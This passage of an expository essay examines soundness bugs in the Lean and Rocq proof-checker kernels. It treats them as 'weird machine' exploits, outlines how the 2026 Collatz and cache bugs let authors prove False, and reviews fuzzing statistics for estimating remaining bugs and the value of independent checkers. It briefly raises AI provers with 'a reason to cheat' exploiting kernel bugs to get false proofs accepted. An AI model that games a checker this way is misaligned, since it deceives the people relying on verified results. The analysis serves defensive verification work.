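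Push runs exactly as written, but on a number that means nothing in the intended design. An attacker can also combine inputs. Pressing Cancel 254 times leaves the number at 2, so two people can walk through free, and the turnstile ends up locked with nothing unusual in its memory. Dullien describes an attacker's inputs as instructions for the weird machine. He describes exploitation as choosing a suitable sane state, entering a weird state from it, and then programming the weird machine until it violates a security property.

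Passengers have little reason to press Cancel before they pay, but a program that pressed the three buttons at random and recorded free entries would find the trick within a few dozen presses.

Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. Anyone who sends a password receives its secret, and the server deletes the pair. An attacker should be able to do no better than guess the 32-bit passwords. Dullien supposes the attacker can flip any one bit of the stored data, and compares two versions of the program.

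One version of the server uses linked lists for speed. Each record holds a password, a secret and the address of the next record. The attacker stores a few pairs so that one of their records sits directly before the defender's, then flips a bit to shift an address by one place. The server now reads the attacker's secret as a password and the defender's password as an address. When the attacker sends their own secret as a password, the server deletes the misaligned record, and its normal clean-up code overwrites the defender's password with the number 12. The attacker can predict this, so they send 12 and receive the defender's secret.

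The other version keeps the pairs in a plain array, with no addresses to corrupt. Dullien proves that an attacker who can flip one bit gains no significant advantage, because an attacker who can't could achieve the same result with at most 10,000 extra steps. The two versions do the same job, but the more elaborate data structure gives an attacker more to exploit.

Dullien also warns that experts routinely misjudge which faults attackers can exploit. He cites several cases in which much of the security community believed a particular corruption was unexploitable until somebody exploited it. Developers could easily make the same mistake when they dismiss a soundness bug because they can't see how to derive False from it.

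### A kernel in a weird state

Dullien and Bratus and colleagues do not discuss the kernels of proof assistants, so the following application of their ideas is an inference.

The intended machine is the logic. Its state is the store of declarations accepted so far, and each input is a new declaration. If the declaration obeys the typing rules, the machine adds it to the store; otherwise the store stays the same. The security property is that every theorem in the store follows from the logic. The kernel is a program that emulates this machine, and it is in a weird state when its store contains an ill-typed declaration.

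The Collatz bug, in which the kernel dropped an unused argument of a container type without checking it, fits Dullien's account of exploitation:

1. The author submits ordinary definitions, including a suitable container type. The store is still in a sane state.
2. The author submits a data type with an ill-typed expression in the unchecked place. The kernel accepts it, and the store is now in a weird state.
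3. The author submits further declarations that use the ill-typed expression. The kernel applies its normal rules to them and ends up accepting a proof of False.

The rules in step 3 go wrong because they assume everything already in the store is well typed. When a proof mentions an earlier theorem, the kernel looks up the theorem's stated type without rechecking its proof, because rechecking every earlier result at each use would take far too long for a library the size of Mathlib. As a result, one bad entry can affect every later declaration that uses it.

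The developers' account, which skybrian reposted, describes the fault as an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's theory. In Dullien's terms, the intended machine was fine, but the program did not emulate it correctly.

The cache bug that OpenAI found in September also shows how extra state helps an attacker. In the logic, whether two terms are equal depends only on the terms. But Lean's kernel cached earlier comparisons, and the cache could change the result of a later one, so an attacker could set up the cache first and then trigger the comparison that mattered.

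The nearest published use of these ideas is *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* (Vanegue, 2014). Vanegue points out that the safety proof supplied with a program typically establishes conditions at chosen points in the code. A different program that meets the same conditions at those points, but does something extra in between, passes with the same proof, which he calls proof aliasing. The checker has made no error here, so proof aliasing is more like a correct proof of an inadequate statement than a soundness bug.

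### Treating input as a language

A group of security researchers has proposed a general defence called language-theoretic security, or LangSec. It draws on the theory of formal languages, in which a language is a set of strings and a recogniser is a program that decides whether a string belongs to the set. LangSec's *The View from the Tower of Babel* states that developers should define all valid inputs as a formal language and write the input-handling code as a recogniser for that language. The program should act on an input only after it has recognised all of it. Programmers usually scatter checks through the program instead, and these checks easily fail to match what the programmers assume about the data.

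The harder a language is to recognise, the more powerful its recogniser has to be. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, use the standard ranking:

- A program with a fixed, finite memory can recognise simple patterns, such as a string of digits.
- Matching nested brackets requires a stack, which is a memory that works like a pile of plates.
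- If one part of a message determines the structure of another, as when a web page's header gives the length of its contents, even a stack is not enough.
- At the top of the ranking are languages that no program can fully recognise, because on some invalid inputs any recogniser would run forever.

They advise using a recogniser strong enough for the language and no stronger. A Dartmouth synopsis goes further and advises designers to stay within the two easiest classes of language, because if valid inputs can be arbitrary programs, no amount of checking or testing will separate the safe ones from the unsafe.

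A dependent type theory like Lean's can't follow that advice. The syntax of an exported proof file is easy to recognise, but the language that matters is the set of well-typed declarations. To recognise those, the kernel has to decide whether two terms are equal after computation, a relation known as definitional equality. The proof's author chooses the terms and therefore chooses what the kernel computes. This Lean proof is three letters long:

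```
example : 123456 * 654321 = 80779853376 := rfl
```

The term `rfl` is a valid proof only if both sides are the same, so the kernel multiplies the numbers to check. An author can also define a long-running function and make a proof depend on its result.

Carneiro proved that definitional equality in Lean's type theory is undecidable. Roughly, he showed how to build two terms that are equal exactly when a given program stops. A procedure that settled every such comparison would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no kernel can both follow Lean's written rules completely and always finish.

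LangSec's reasoning, which suggests that nobody can secure this design, is probably too pessimistic for proof checkers. The Dartmouth synopsis says that no partial solution to telling safe inputs from unsafe ones is likely to be good enough. A web server that rejected every request it was unsure about would lose customers, but a kernel can safely reject every proof it can't settle. Users will sometimes have to rewrite a valid proof, but rejecting it won't let a false theorem through.

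This works only if every part of the kernel treats "could not settle" as a reason to reject. Two of the September bugs broke that rule, the one in which a stuck computation counted as "no" and the one in the cache. An incomplete test is safe when a "no" always leads to rejection, but not when the kernel uses a "no" to permit something. So undecidability contributed to these bugs indirectly, by forcing the developers to handle a third possible outcome throughout the code, and they missed some cases.

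LangSec's criticism of scattered checks applies more directly to Lean. One of Lean's September changes concerns data types that refer to themselves. A type being defined may appear in its own definition only with its own parameters. The front end already enforced this rule, but the kernel could miss a violation, for instance where a simplification step would erase it. The kernel now enforces the full rule. The developers class the change as hardening, not a bug fix, but until September only the front end enforced the full rule, and a hostile author can bypass the front end.

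A kernel like Lean's probably can't check a whole declaration before acting on any of it, because it has to compute with some parts to check the rest. A more realistic goal is to check each part before computing with it. Lean's code for nested types failed to do this when it discarded an argument and then checked only what was left.

Sassaman and colleagues also note that beyond a fairly low level in the ranking, no general method can determine whether two recognisers accept the same language. So no tool can determine, for any two proof checkers, whether they always agree. It may still be possible to prove that two particular checkers agree.

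### How much belongs in the kernel?

A kernel that has to recognise less has fewer ways to enter a weird state, so arguments about soundness are partly about what kernels should contain. Slides that Lean (2026) published in June list "a small trusted kernel" among Lean's strengths. That kernel is small compared with the rest of Lean, but HOL Light, a proof assistant that follows the LCF design, has a kernel of about 500 lines, roughly a sixteenth the size of Lean's.

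After Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, asked in a July post on his blog Machine Logic why everything is in the kernel. He observes that only the systems that keep proof terms seem to need to put everything there. In Isabelle, recursive functions are not part of the logic. When a user defines one, code outside the kernel builds a plain definition and derives the recursive equations from it using the kernel's basic rules. If that code has a bug, the derivation fails and the user sees an error.

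Rocq and Lean instead build data types into the logic itself, so their kernels have to handle them. Both systems essentially use the calculus of inductive constructions, which researchers had created by the mid-1990s when they added data types to an existing logic, according to *50 years of proof assistants*, Paulson's history of the field.

The table compares these kernels with Metamath Zero, which Carneiro designed to have a very simple checker:

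| System | Form in which a proof arrives | Computation during checking | Data types and recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | Calls to ten basic inference functions | Only the simplest case, a function applied to its own variable | Code outside the kernel derives them |
| Metamath Zero | A file that sets out the steps | Substitution, and unfolding a definition where the file asks for it | Libraries derive them from axioms |
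| Lean | A proof term | Unfolding definitions, running recursive functions, fast big-number arithmetic | Kernel checks each data type and generates its eliminator |
| Rocq | A proof term | As in Lean, with additional fast evaluators and machine numbers | Kernel checks data types and checks that recursive functions terminate |

There are good reasons to have a rich kernel. The multiplication above takes three letters to prove in Lean. In HOL Light, a tactic would have to carry it out digit by digit, with a kernel step for each piece of arithmetic, and storing all those steps would take far more space. Some proofs would be impractical without computation in the kernel, such as Rocq's proof of the four colour theorem, in which the kernel runs a program that checks hundreds of map configurations. Users of Rocq and Lean also write programs in the same language as their proofs, and want the system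 to run them.

Metamath Zero complicates Paulson's diagnosis because it shows that keeping proofs need not make a kernel large. It keeps a proof file that a separate program can check, and its checker is very simple. The file specifies which definitions to unfold, so the checker never has to search for a way to make two terms equal. The complexity comes from leaving steps out of the proof for the kernel to redo, which Lean and Rocq do to save space and effort. The drawback of Metamath Zero's approach is that some other program has to write out all the details.

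The eight Lean bugs fixed in the summer of 2026 support Paulson's side. At least five of them involved nested data types, generated eliminators, modules or the special treatment of propositions, and HOL Light's kernel has none of these features. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Lean, because nobody appears to have published an AI search of HOL Light on the same scale, and a bug in its kernel could have gone unnoticed for the same reasons that Lean's did.

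Small LCF kernels also have a problem that doesn't show up in a line count. A proof in HOL Light is a program in OCaml, a general-purpose language, and it runs in the same process as the kernel. OCaml's type system stops ordinary code from forging a theorem, but OCaml also has a function that bypasses these checks. In LangSec's terms, HOL Light has a tiny kernel and an enormous input language. This design suits people who trust each other's code. For proofs from an AI prover with a reason to cheat, a proof file that contains no programs is much safer, even if its checker is larger. Metamath Zero has both a small checker and proof files that contain no programs, though far fewer people use it.

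### Where the analogy with exploits fails

Most soundness bugs are mistakes in logic that do not corrupt memory, and some are so direct that the idea of a weird state adds nothing. For example, for every whole number y there is some whole number x different from y. A substitution rule lets a user replace y with another expression. If the kernel simply puts x in place of y, the result is that some x is different from itself, which is false. A correct rule renames the original x before substituting. A kernel that skipped the renaming would go from a true theorem to a false one in a single step, without corrupting memory. HOL Light's kernel also has to handle this case correctly.

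Dullien's definition is broad enough to cover such a case, since a store that contains a false theorem corresponds to no state of the logic. But entering the weird state then already violates the security property, so the weird machine needs no further programming. If the mistake is in the written rules, there is no weird state, because the kernel correctly implements an inconsistent logic.

Weird machines also tend to be hard to program. An attacker has to discover what each strange instruction does, and several may have unwanted side effects. Dullien points out that the power of a given weird machine is unknown in advance. Attacking a kernel gets much easier after the first step, because the remaining instructions are the documented rules of the logic, which behave predictably. Once the attacker uses those rules to derive False, every other theorem follows in one more step, so the attacker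 doesn't need a long exploit program. Almost all the difficulty is in finding the first step, and a search that can submit many candidates and read the source code is good at that.

One of the 2026 bugs does fit the traditional picture. The counter overflow in Lean's runtime corrupted memory, and an OpenAI model used the corruption to prove False. Checkers that don't run on Lean's runtime were unaffected.

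Operating systems make exploits harder to write by placing code and data at random addresses, but this does nothing against a logic error, since a proof doesn't depend on where the kernel sits in memory. Dullien prefers defences that detect large classes of weird states and stop the program, and these also suit proof checkers. In the turnstile, the code for every button could begin by shutting the machine down if the number was not 0 or 1. After someone pressed Cancel on a locked turnstile, the next press of any button would disable it, which would stop the free rides even if Cancel kept its bug. Lean's kernel now does something similar when it checks the eliminators it has generated. That check looks for the mismatch that the cache exploit relied on, so it would probably have stopped the exploit even if the developers had never found the fault in the cache.

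## Whether bug discovery runs out and how to estimate what remains

The Lean developers fixed eight soundness bugs in under eight weeks in the summer of 2026, and anyone who relies on the kernel will want to know how many are left. The obvious evidence is the record of bug reports. If people keep looking and the reports stop, the bugs may have run out, or the remaining ones may be much harder for that search to find.

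### Why a flat bug curve is weak evidence

Imagine a program with ten bugs. On each input, a fuzzer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the easiest bug, 1 in 10,000 for the next, and so on down to 1 in 10¹² for the hardest. At a million inputs a day, some of the average waits are:

| Bug | Chance per input | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 10³ | 1.4 minutes |
| 4th | 1 in 10⁶ | 1 day |
| 5th | 1 in 10⁷ | 10 days |
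| 6th | 1 in 10⁸ | 100 days |
| 7th | 1 in 10⁹ | 2.7 years |
| 8th | 1 in 10¹⁰ | 27 years |
| 10th | 1 in 10¹² | 2,700 years |

The fuzzer will probably find six bugs in its first year and then nothing for a year or more. A program with only the six easiest bugs would probably produce the same record, so a tester can't tell from the record whether four bugs remain or none.

The time since the last discovery is a poor guide too. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) describes a week-long run of the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a JPEG image library, in which AFL counted new paths through the program. At the 12-hour mark, AFL had found no new path for 18 minutes, although a better estimate put the average wait at about a minute and a half. At 24 hours, it had found a new path only 31 seconds earlier, but the estimated average wait had risen to about 15 minutes.

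In a keynote talk, Dullien described a related mistake. When a researcher takes several months to find a critical flaw, people conclude that the next one will take at least as long, which he calls a false sense of security. The effort needed to find a flaw varies randomly around its average, and what researchers learn from the first search can make the next one easier. What happened with Lean over the summer fits this pattern. The Collatz bug had been in every earlier release of Lean 4, and the developers fixed six more soundness bugs within seven weeks of fixing that one.

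### The cost of each extra bug

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much more searching each additional discovery takes. They ran two popular coverage-guided fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on nearly 300 open-source programs and used more than four years of processor time:

| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
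| 25 from a Google test suite, each with at least one known vulnerability | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
| 6 widely used programs | AFL | 96 hours, or 90 days for libxml2 | 10 |

The researchers recorded when each run found a vulnerability, crashed, or reached new code. They simulated doubling the number of machines by halving every recorded time, rather than running the fuzzers on hundreds of machines. This assumes that two machines test twice as many inputs as one and share every discovery instantly. Real machines would do somewhat worse, so the method gives a lower limit on the number of machines needed.

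With the fuzzer and running time fixed, each doubling of the number of machines led to roughly the same number of additional bugs found, so each additional bug required multiplying the number of machines by about the same factor. On the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, a linear fit of additional vulnerabilities found against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation.

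Böhme and Falk apply this to an imaginary case. Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million machines for a month and finds five. After Google fixes them, an attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines would find at most five more in a month.

This happens in the ten-bug program because its bugs are spread evenly over powers of ten, so each tenfold increase in inputs is enough to find roughly one more. Böhme and Falk give a similar explanation, assuming that a few bugs are very easy to hit and many are very hard. The straight line appeared when they simulated 1,000 such bugs. It did not appear with only one bug, because the chance of finding that bug rises almost in proportion to the number of machines until the bug is likely to be found.

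Finding the same bugs again takes far fewer machines than finding new ones. With linear scaling, 512 machines would need less than a minute to produce as many crashing runs as one machine did in nearly six hours. An attacker who runs the defender's fuzzer on a similar budget therefore finds mostly bugs that the defender has already had a chance to fix.

Some of their results also show how a flat curve can mislead:

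- LibFuzzer never found the known vulnerabilities in two of the 25 programs, HarfBuzz and Little CMS. A tester who didn't already know about them would have had a clean record and a faulty program.
- On Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.
- On libxml2, which reads XML files, coverage rose unexpectedly, so Böhme and Falk extended the runs to 90 days. They found two phases, each with its own straight line. A forecast from the first phase would have missed the second.

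All of this holds only while the fuzzer stays the same. Cornelius Aschermann, a security researcher quoted by Böhme and Falk, pointed out that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed, and that better ways of altering inputs can reduce the effort required by orders of magnitude.

### Estimating what a search has not seen

Ecologists who sample the insects in a rainforest have a similar problem. They can't count the species they missed, but the rare species in their sample help them estimate how many there are. Böhme treats fuzzing the same way. Each test input is like an insect, and its species is some behaviour the tester can observe, such as the path the input takes through the program.

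The main tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed with the statistician I. J. Good while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. Let n be the number of inputs and f₁ the number of behaviours that exactly one input has shown. The chance that the next input shows something new is then about f₁/n. The reasoning is short:

1. Draw n inputs independently from the same distribution, then set one aside at random.
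2. The one set aside shows something that the other n − 1 don't only if its behaviour occurs exactly once among all n.
3. There are f₁ inputs like that, so the chance of having set one aside is f₁/n.
4. The order of independent inputs doesn't matter, so the one set aside is just like a fresh input that arrives after the others. For large n, one more or less makes almost no difference.

If behaviour i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of f₁ is the sum of n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all behaviours. Dividing by n leaves the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that the last input shows a behaviour that the first n − 1 missed.

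If 20 behaviours have each appeared exactly once in a million inputs, the estimated chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is 20 in a million, so the tester can expect to try about 50,000 more inputs before seeing anything new.

Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* distinguishes the chance that the next input shows anything new from the residual risk, the chance that it reveals a new bug. If the search has found no bugs so far, any input that triggers one would show something new, so the residual risk can't exceed the chance of something new. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* uses the estimate this way for searches that found no vulnerability. The tester must be able to recognise the bug, though, so a soundness bug that never leads to a proof of False could pass unnoticed.

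If the inputs are independent, the rule of three gives a tighter upper limit on the rate of bugs alone, about 3 per million inputs here. The Good–Turing figure is useful because it shows how quickly a search is still reaching unfamiliar behaviour, where an undiscovered bug could easily be.

### How many behaviours remain

A second estimate, from the statistician Anne Chao, gives the number of behaviours the search hasn't seen. Let f₂ be the number of behaviours that exactly two inputs have shown. The number unseen is then at least about:

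f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If a search has seen 20 behaviours once and 10 twice, the estimate is 20²/(2 × 10), or 20 unseen behaviours. Many behaviours seen once and few seen twice suggest that there are many rare behaviours, so the search has probably missed many others.

To derive the formula, let λ be the expected number of times a search sees a given rare behaviour. The expected numbers of behaviours seen zero times, once and twice are roughly the sums of e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2 over all rare behaviours. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum is at most twice the product of the other two, which rearranges to the formula. The formula therefore underestimates the number of unseen behaviours unless the rare behaviours are all about equally likely.

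The libjpeg-turbo run allows a rough test of such estimates because AFL ran for a week. The table shows estimates from Chao's formula and two alternatives, the first-order and second-order jackknife, using the counts Böhme reports for the first day. The 24-hour figures are approximate because he gives only a rough number of paths at that point.

| Estimated total number of paths | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
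|---|---|---|
| Chao | 6,371 | About 5,200 |
| First-order jackknife | 5,391 | About 5,190 |
| Second-order jackknife | 5,768 | About 5,240 |

AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. All three 24-hour estimates were too low, although they were based on twice as much data as the 12-hour ones. At 24 hours, Chao's formula implied that AFL had found about 98% of the paths, with roughly 107 left, and Böhme suggests that a tester might reasonably stop there. AFL went on to find about 300 more. The first-order jackknife was almost exactly right at 12 hours, but that was probably luck, since it was about 200 too low at 24 hours.

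This is one run on one program. Böhme also tested the methods on six programs, with ten runs of 100 hours on each. He reports that bias was reasonably low and that the estimates improved with more inputs.

### Searches that learn

One likely reason for the low estimates is that AFL keeps inputs that reach something new and makes further inputs from them. The Good–Turing argument assumes that every input comes from the same distribution, but AFL's distribution keeps changing. A path with a one in a billion chance on the first day might have a one in a million chance on the third, once AFL has found a neighbouring path. The earlier counts don't include this increase, so the estimate tends to understate future discoveries. Böhme calls this adaptive bias and argues that it shrinks over time, because the distribution changes less as the fuzzer makes fewer discoveries.

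The problem was still unsettled in 2021. According to an abstract in that year's programme of ESEC/FSE, a software engineering conference, no common method could guarantee an unbiased estimate of residual risk for coverage-guided fuzzers. At the same conference, Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz presented a paper on this problem, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* ("greybox" is another name for coverage-guided).

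One simple way to avoid the bias is to freeze the fuzzer's queue, generate another million inputs from it, and count the behaviours that occur exactly once among them. The estimate is valid because the distribution is now fixed, but it applies only to the fuzzer with that frozen queue. AI provers have the same limitation. Developers can freeze a version and get a sound estimate of how often it does something new, but that estimate no longer applies after the next round of training on accepted proofs.

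Testers also want to know how close a search is to covering all the code it could reach. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) defines this total as the amount of code in the fuzzer's search space. Analysing the program without running it gives an upper limit, but an efficient way to compute the exact figure would solve the general problem of verifying software, so testers have to estimate it. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) tests 12 estimators, including Chao's and the two jackknifes. Others have found that such estimates tend to be too low, as they were at 24 hours for libjpeg-turbo.

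Even an exact coverage figure would have limited value for a proof checker. The rate of new coverage always falls as a search continues, and *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives the example of stopping when that rate drops below 10 new branches per 15 minutes. A search could have covered every line of Lean's kernel without finding the cache bug, which depended on the order of particular comparisons.

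### Why a stronger model resets the estimate

Each of these figures applies only to a program searched in one particular way. Böhme compares a fuzzer's limits to those of a net, which can't catch fish smaller than its mesh. A thousand hauls without a new species would be good evidence that the net has caught nearly every species it can, but wouldn't show whether smaller fish remain. If the mesh were made finer, the earlier hauls would be nearly useless for predicting the next one.

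The estimates also don't extend very far, even for an unchanged search. Ecologists advise against forecasting beyond twice the size of the sample. Böhme cites a mathematical result that extends the range, but after a million inputs it would cover only about 13 million more, too few to predict what a search a thousand times larger would find.

At Rocq's old rate of about one new critical bug a year, the expected number in any 72-hour period was 0.008. If bugs turned up at random at that rate, the chance of finding seven or more in 72 hours would be less than 1 in 10¹⁸. Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven proofs of False in that time. Even if some of them shared a bug, the old rate was clearly no guide to what a different searcher would find.

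The earlier rate was accurate for people who were probably doing other things most of the time. Some of the increase came from the model's undivided effort and the expert tips it received, and the published figures don't show how much came from its ability.

However, a stronger model can find only bugs that earlier searches missed or that new code has introduced, because fixed bugs stay fixed. Developers also gain if the strongest models search on their behalf first. OpenAI found three of Lean's bugs with internal models and reported them, so an attacker with a weaker model would then have had to find a bug that those models had missed. Böhme and Falk's results suggest that this would take a lot of computation.

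### Do bugs run out?

People debated this for ordinary software long before AI models could search for bugs. The usual reason to look for security flaws is that every flaw found and fixed leaves fewer for criminals. In *Is finding security holes a good idea*, Rescorla examined the data and found no clear improvement. He could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate for long periods, in which case a great deal of work on finding and patching flaws brings little benefit. But Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter argued in 2006 that software can become more secure with age.

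A constant rate of bug reports has several possible explanations, and only some of them mean that searching is futile. There may be so many bugs that finding a few makes no difference. The number of bugs may be falling while people search harder or with better tools. Or new code may introduce bugs as fast as people remove them.

For the last possibility, suppose that developers add two bugs a year, and that each year people find and fix half the bugs present. The number settles at four, because each year people fix two and the developers add two more. Reports continue at two a year indefinitely, even though every bug eventually gets fixed. If the developers stopped changing the program, reports would fall to one the next year, and then to about one every two years.

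*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers a more pessimistic possibility, that vulnerabilities are dense in the mathematical sense, like fractions on the number line, where there is always another between any two. If so, they would never run out. This seems unlikely for a kernel, because a single repair blocks every input that triggers a given soundness bug, even if there are infinitely many.

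#### Why a kernel's bugs might run out

Bug discovery is much more likely to run out in a proof checker's kernel than in a browser or an operating system, because the kernel is so much smaller. Böhme and Falk's exponential growth in the computing needed to find new bugs comes from a long tail of ever rarer bugs, and a small kernel may have only a few of them.

Fixes also accumulate. The Lean Kernel Arena's test files include several of the 2026 exploits, so if one of those bugs came back, the tests would probably catch it quickly. Some repairs, such as the new check on generated eliminators, should also block bugs that nobody has found yet.

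#### Why they might not

The strongest evidence that bug discovery has not run out is that Lean's September bugs were found after a deliberate effort to harden the kernel. The August release added earlier and more explicit checks, but at least one of the September bugs, the one in the cache, was already in version 4.28.0 and went unnoticed in the August review.

Kernels also change. Lean lists 208 changes in version 4.33.0 and 159 in version 4.34.0. Most were outside the kernel, but some replaced kernel code or gave it new limits. The developers rewrote the cache behind #14806, and the old cache presumably looked just as reasonable as the new one when it was written. Repairs can also miss copies of the same mistake. The developers had to apply the fix for #14807 to a second copy of the faulty check in another file.

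New features can also create risks outside the kernel. Until August, Lean treated floating-point numbers as black boxes, so it could prove almost nothing about calculations with them. Version 4.33.0 gave them a logical definition, which must agree with the compiled arithmetic in every case. A disagreement could let someone prove False with `native_decide`, as happened with the string function that Trail of Bits examined. The developers compared the two on cases from Berkeley TestFloat, a standard test suite. That should catch common errors, but Carneiro's doubts about testing apply here too.

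If developers stopped adding features to a kernel, the number of bugs left in it should fall. Repairs would still change the code, but far less than new features do. How fast the number falls would depend on how many people search for bugs and which models they use.

### What would give a real estimate

The most useful data would show how often separate searches find the same bug. Biologists use the same idea to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

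Cai and colleagues' study of BCF's proof checker has enough data for a rough version of the calculation. Leaving out the two bugs that failed proofs revealed first, the audit found nine bugs, and fuzzing found five, three of which the audit had also found. If the audit found the same share of all the bugs, 60%, there were 9/0.6 = 15. The two methods together found 11, which suggests that about four remained undiscovered.

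That figure is very rough. With four bugs in common, the estimate would have been about 11, and with two it would have been about 23. It also assumes that bugs that are hard for one method to find are no harder than average for the other. If both methods mostly find the easy bugs, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. But an audit and a fuzzer may be good at finding different kinds of bugs, which would make the estimate too high.

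Repeated searches by one model would give data of the same kind. Imagine that a model searches a kernel 100 times and produces 52 proofs of False, which turn out to use seven different bugs. It finds them 30, 12, 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. Three bugs appear once and one appears twice:

- The Good–Turing estimate is that 3 in 52 of the model's next finds, or about 6%, will be new bugs.
- Chao's formula gives 3²/(2 × 1) = 4.5, so at least four or five more bugs are within the model's reach.

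If the model had instead found each of the seven bugs at least five times, both estimates would be zero. The developers could then be fairly confident that this model, with these instructions, had little left to find. Stérin's published result reports only that Claude found seven proofs of False in Rocq, which could have happened in either case.

A third method uses known bugs to estimate how many a search misses. A model could search the last version of Lean before the July fixes, which probably contained all eight of the bugs that the developers later repaired. If it found six of the eight, its success rate on known bugs would be 75%. If it also found two bugs that nobody had reported, the same rate would imply about 2.7 unreported bugs in total, so perhaps one would remain. This estimate would probably be too low, because the known bugs are likely to be the easier ones to find. A recent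 model might also have read the release notes or the Arena's test files during training, in which case it could have remembered the known bugs rather than discovered them.

Very little of the data needed to estimate how many bugs remain is public. Lean's developers fix bugs soon after hearing of them, which is right for users but means that later searches of the current version can't find the same bugs again. Nobody appears to have published how many attempts any of the 2026 searches made, how many failed, or how often they found the same bug twice. Watzinger and colleagues' repeated campaigns on zero-knowledge systems show that such measurements are practical.

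The closest thing to an overlap in the 2026 reports is the nanoda bug that Jeremy Chen reported and that Kumar's disproof also exploited. The two finds may not be independent, because Kumar's model may have seen Chen's report.

A developer could start collecting the data without waiting for anyone else by keeping one old version of the kernel unchanged and running each new model on it with the same instructions and budget. They would record every proof of False along with the bug it used, and fix the bugs in the current version as usual. After a few models, the record would show what share of the bugs each new model found were already known, and whether that share was rising.

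## Whether several independent checkers solve the problem

Nobody knows how many soundness bugs remain in Lean's kernel, but users may not need to know if they never rely on a single kernel. In March 2026 Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, accepted that people would find bugs in kernels. He argued that a proof should have to pass several kernels written separately by different people, so that an exploit would have to work against every one of them. Lean's developers made the related point in their June slides that when independent kernels disagree about a proof, the disagreement exposes bugs that checking with either one alone would miss.

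Each kernel has its own trigger set, and a false theorem gets past two kernels only if its proof exploits bugs in both. Two kernels could each have a dozen bugs and still be safe together if no single proof works against both. How much protection a second kernel adds depends on how much the two trigger sets overlap and how hard it is for a search to reach that overlap.

### Checking a suspect proof

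Suppose a stranger sends you a Lean proof of a famous conjecture. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes the safest way to check it:

1. You write a "challenge" file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The stranger's "solution" file states the same theorem and proves it. You also list the axioms you will allow.
2. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox, which limits where the code can write on your computer.
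3. It exports each result to a file in the kernel's language.
4. It confirms that the theorem and every definition in its statement are the same in both files, and that the proof uses only the axioms you allowed.
5. Lean's kernel checks the exported solution from the beginning.
6. If you have switched on the option, nanoda checks it as well.

The sample configuration leaves the last step off, so you have to assume that Lean's kernel is correct. If you include that step, you need only assume that at least one of Lean's kernel and nanoda is correct. You can also give the exported file to other checkers.

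Extra kernels don't help with the other assumptions. The sandbox has to work, and you must not have compiled the stranger's file beforehand, because its code could have altered your copy of the statement. The challenge also has to state the intended problem. Lean's developers give the example of a challenge that leaves a blank for the solver to say whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. The solver could fill the blank with the hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself, and every correct kernel would accept that proof.

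### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena, the public test site for Lean checkers, ranks its entries first by how few invalid proofs they accept. On 28 November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and TeX. The tests were 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and 30 corner cases where a checker may give either answer.

Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six. One of the nine, metalean-fast, still accepted the test based on the Collatz bug. In July, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* described vow-lean-kernel, another of the nine, as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the same version accepted two invalid proofs in November.

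Lean's official kernel, version 4.35.0, and nanoda both rejected all 97 invalid proofs. This mainly shows that they no longer have the known bugs, since developers add a test when they learn of a bug and then repair the kernel. When Joachim Breitner announced the site in January, James Hanson pointed out in Breitner's discussion thread *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026) that nanoda accepted one test it should have rejected.

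The errors overlap a good deal. The nine checkers wrongly accepted proofs 29 times, on only 14 of the 97 tests, and seven of those 14 invalid proofs were accepted by more than one checker. Six checkers accepted the same invalid proof in a test involving nested types. Two pairs of checkers have closely related names and presumably share code, but even if each pair counts as one project, four separate projects made that mistake. Leaving out those two pairs, there are 23 cases in which two checkers accepted the same invalid proof, while checkers that failed independently at the same rates would produce three or four. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because people write tests for the mistakes they expect developers to make.

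Running more kernels takes very little processor time. The official kernel needs about 34 minutes to check Mathlib, nanoda needs 16, and the fastest entry needs about one. The greater drawback is that one of the kernels may reject a valid proof. Lean4Lean rejected seven of the 150 valid tests, including a large one called navier-stokes-euler.

### What a second checker adds

If two checkers each wrongly accept 1 in 1,000 invalid inputs, and their failures are independent, the probability that both accept a given invalid input is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million.

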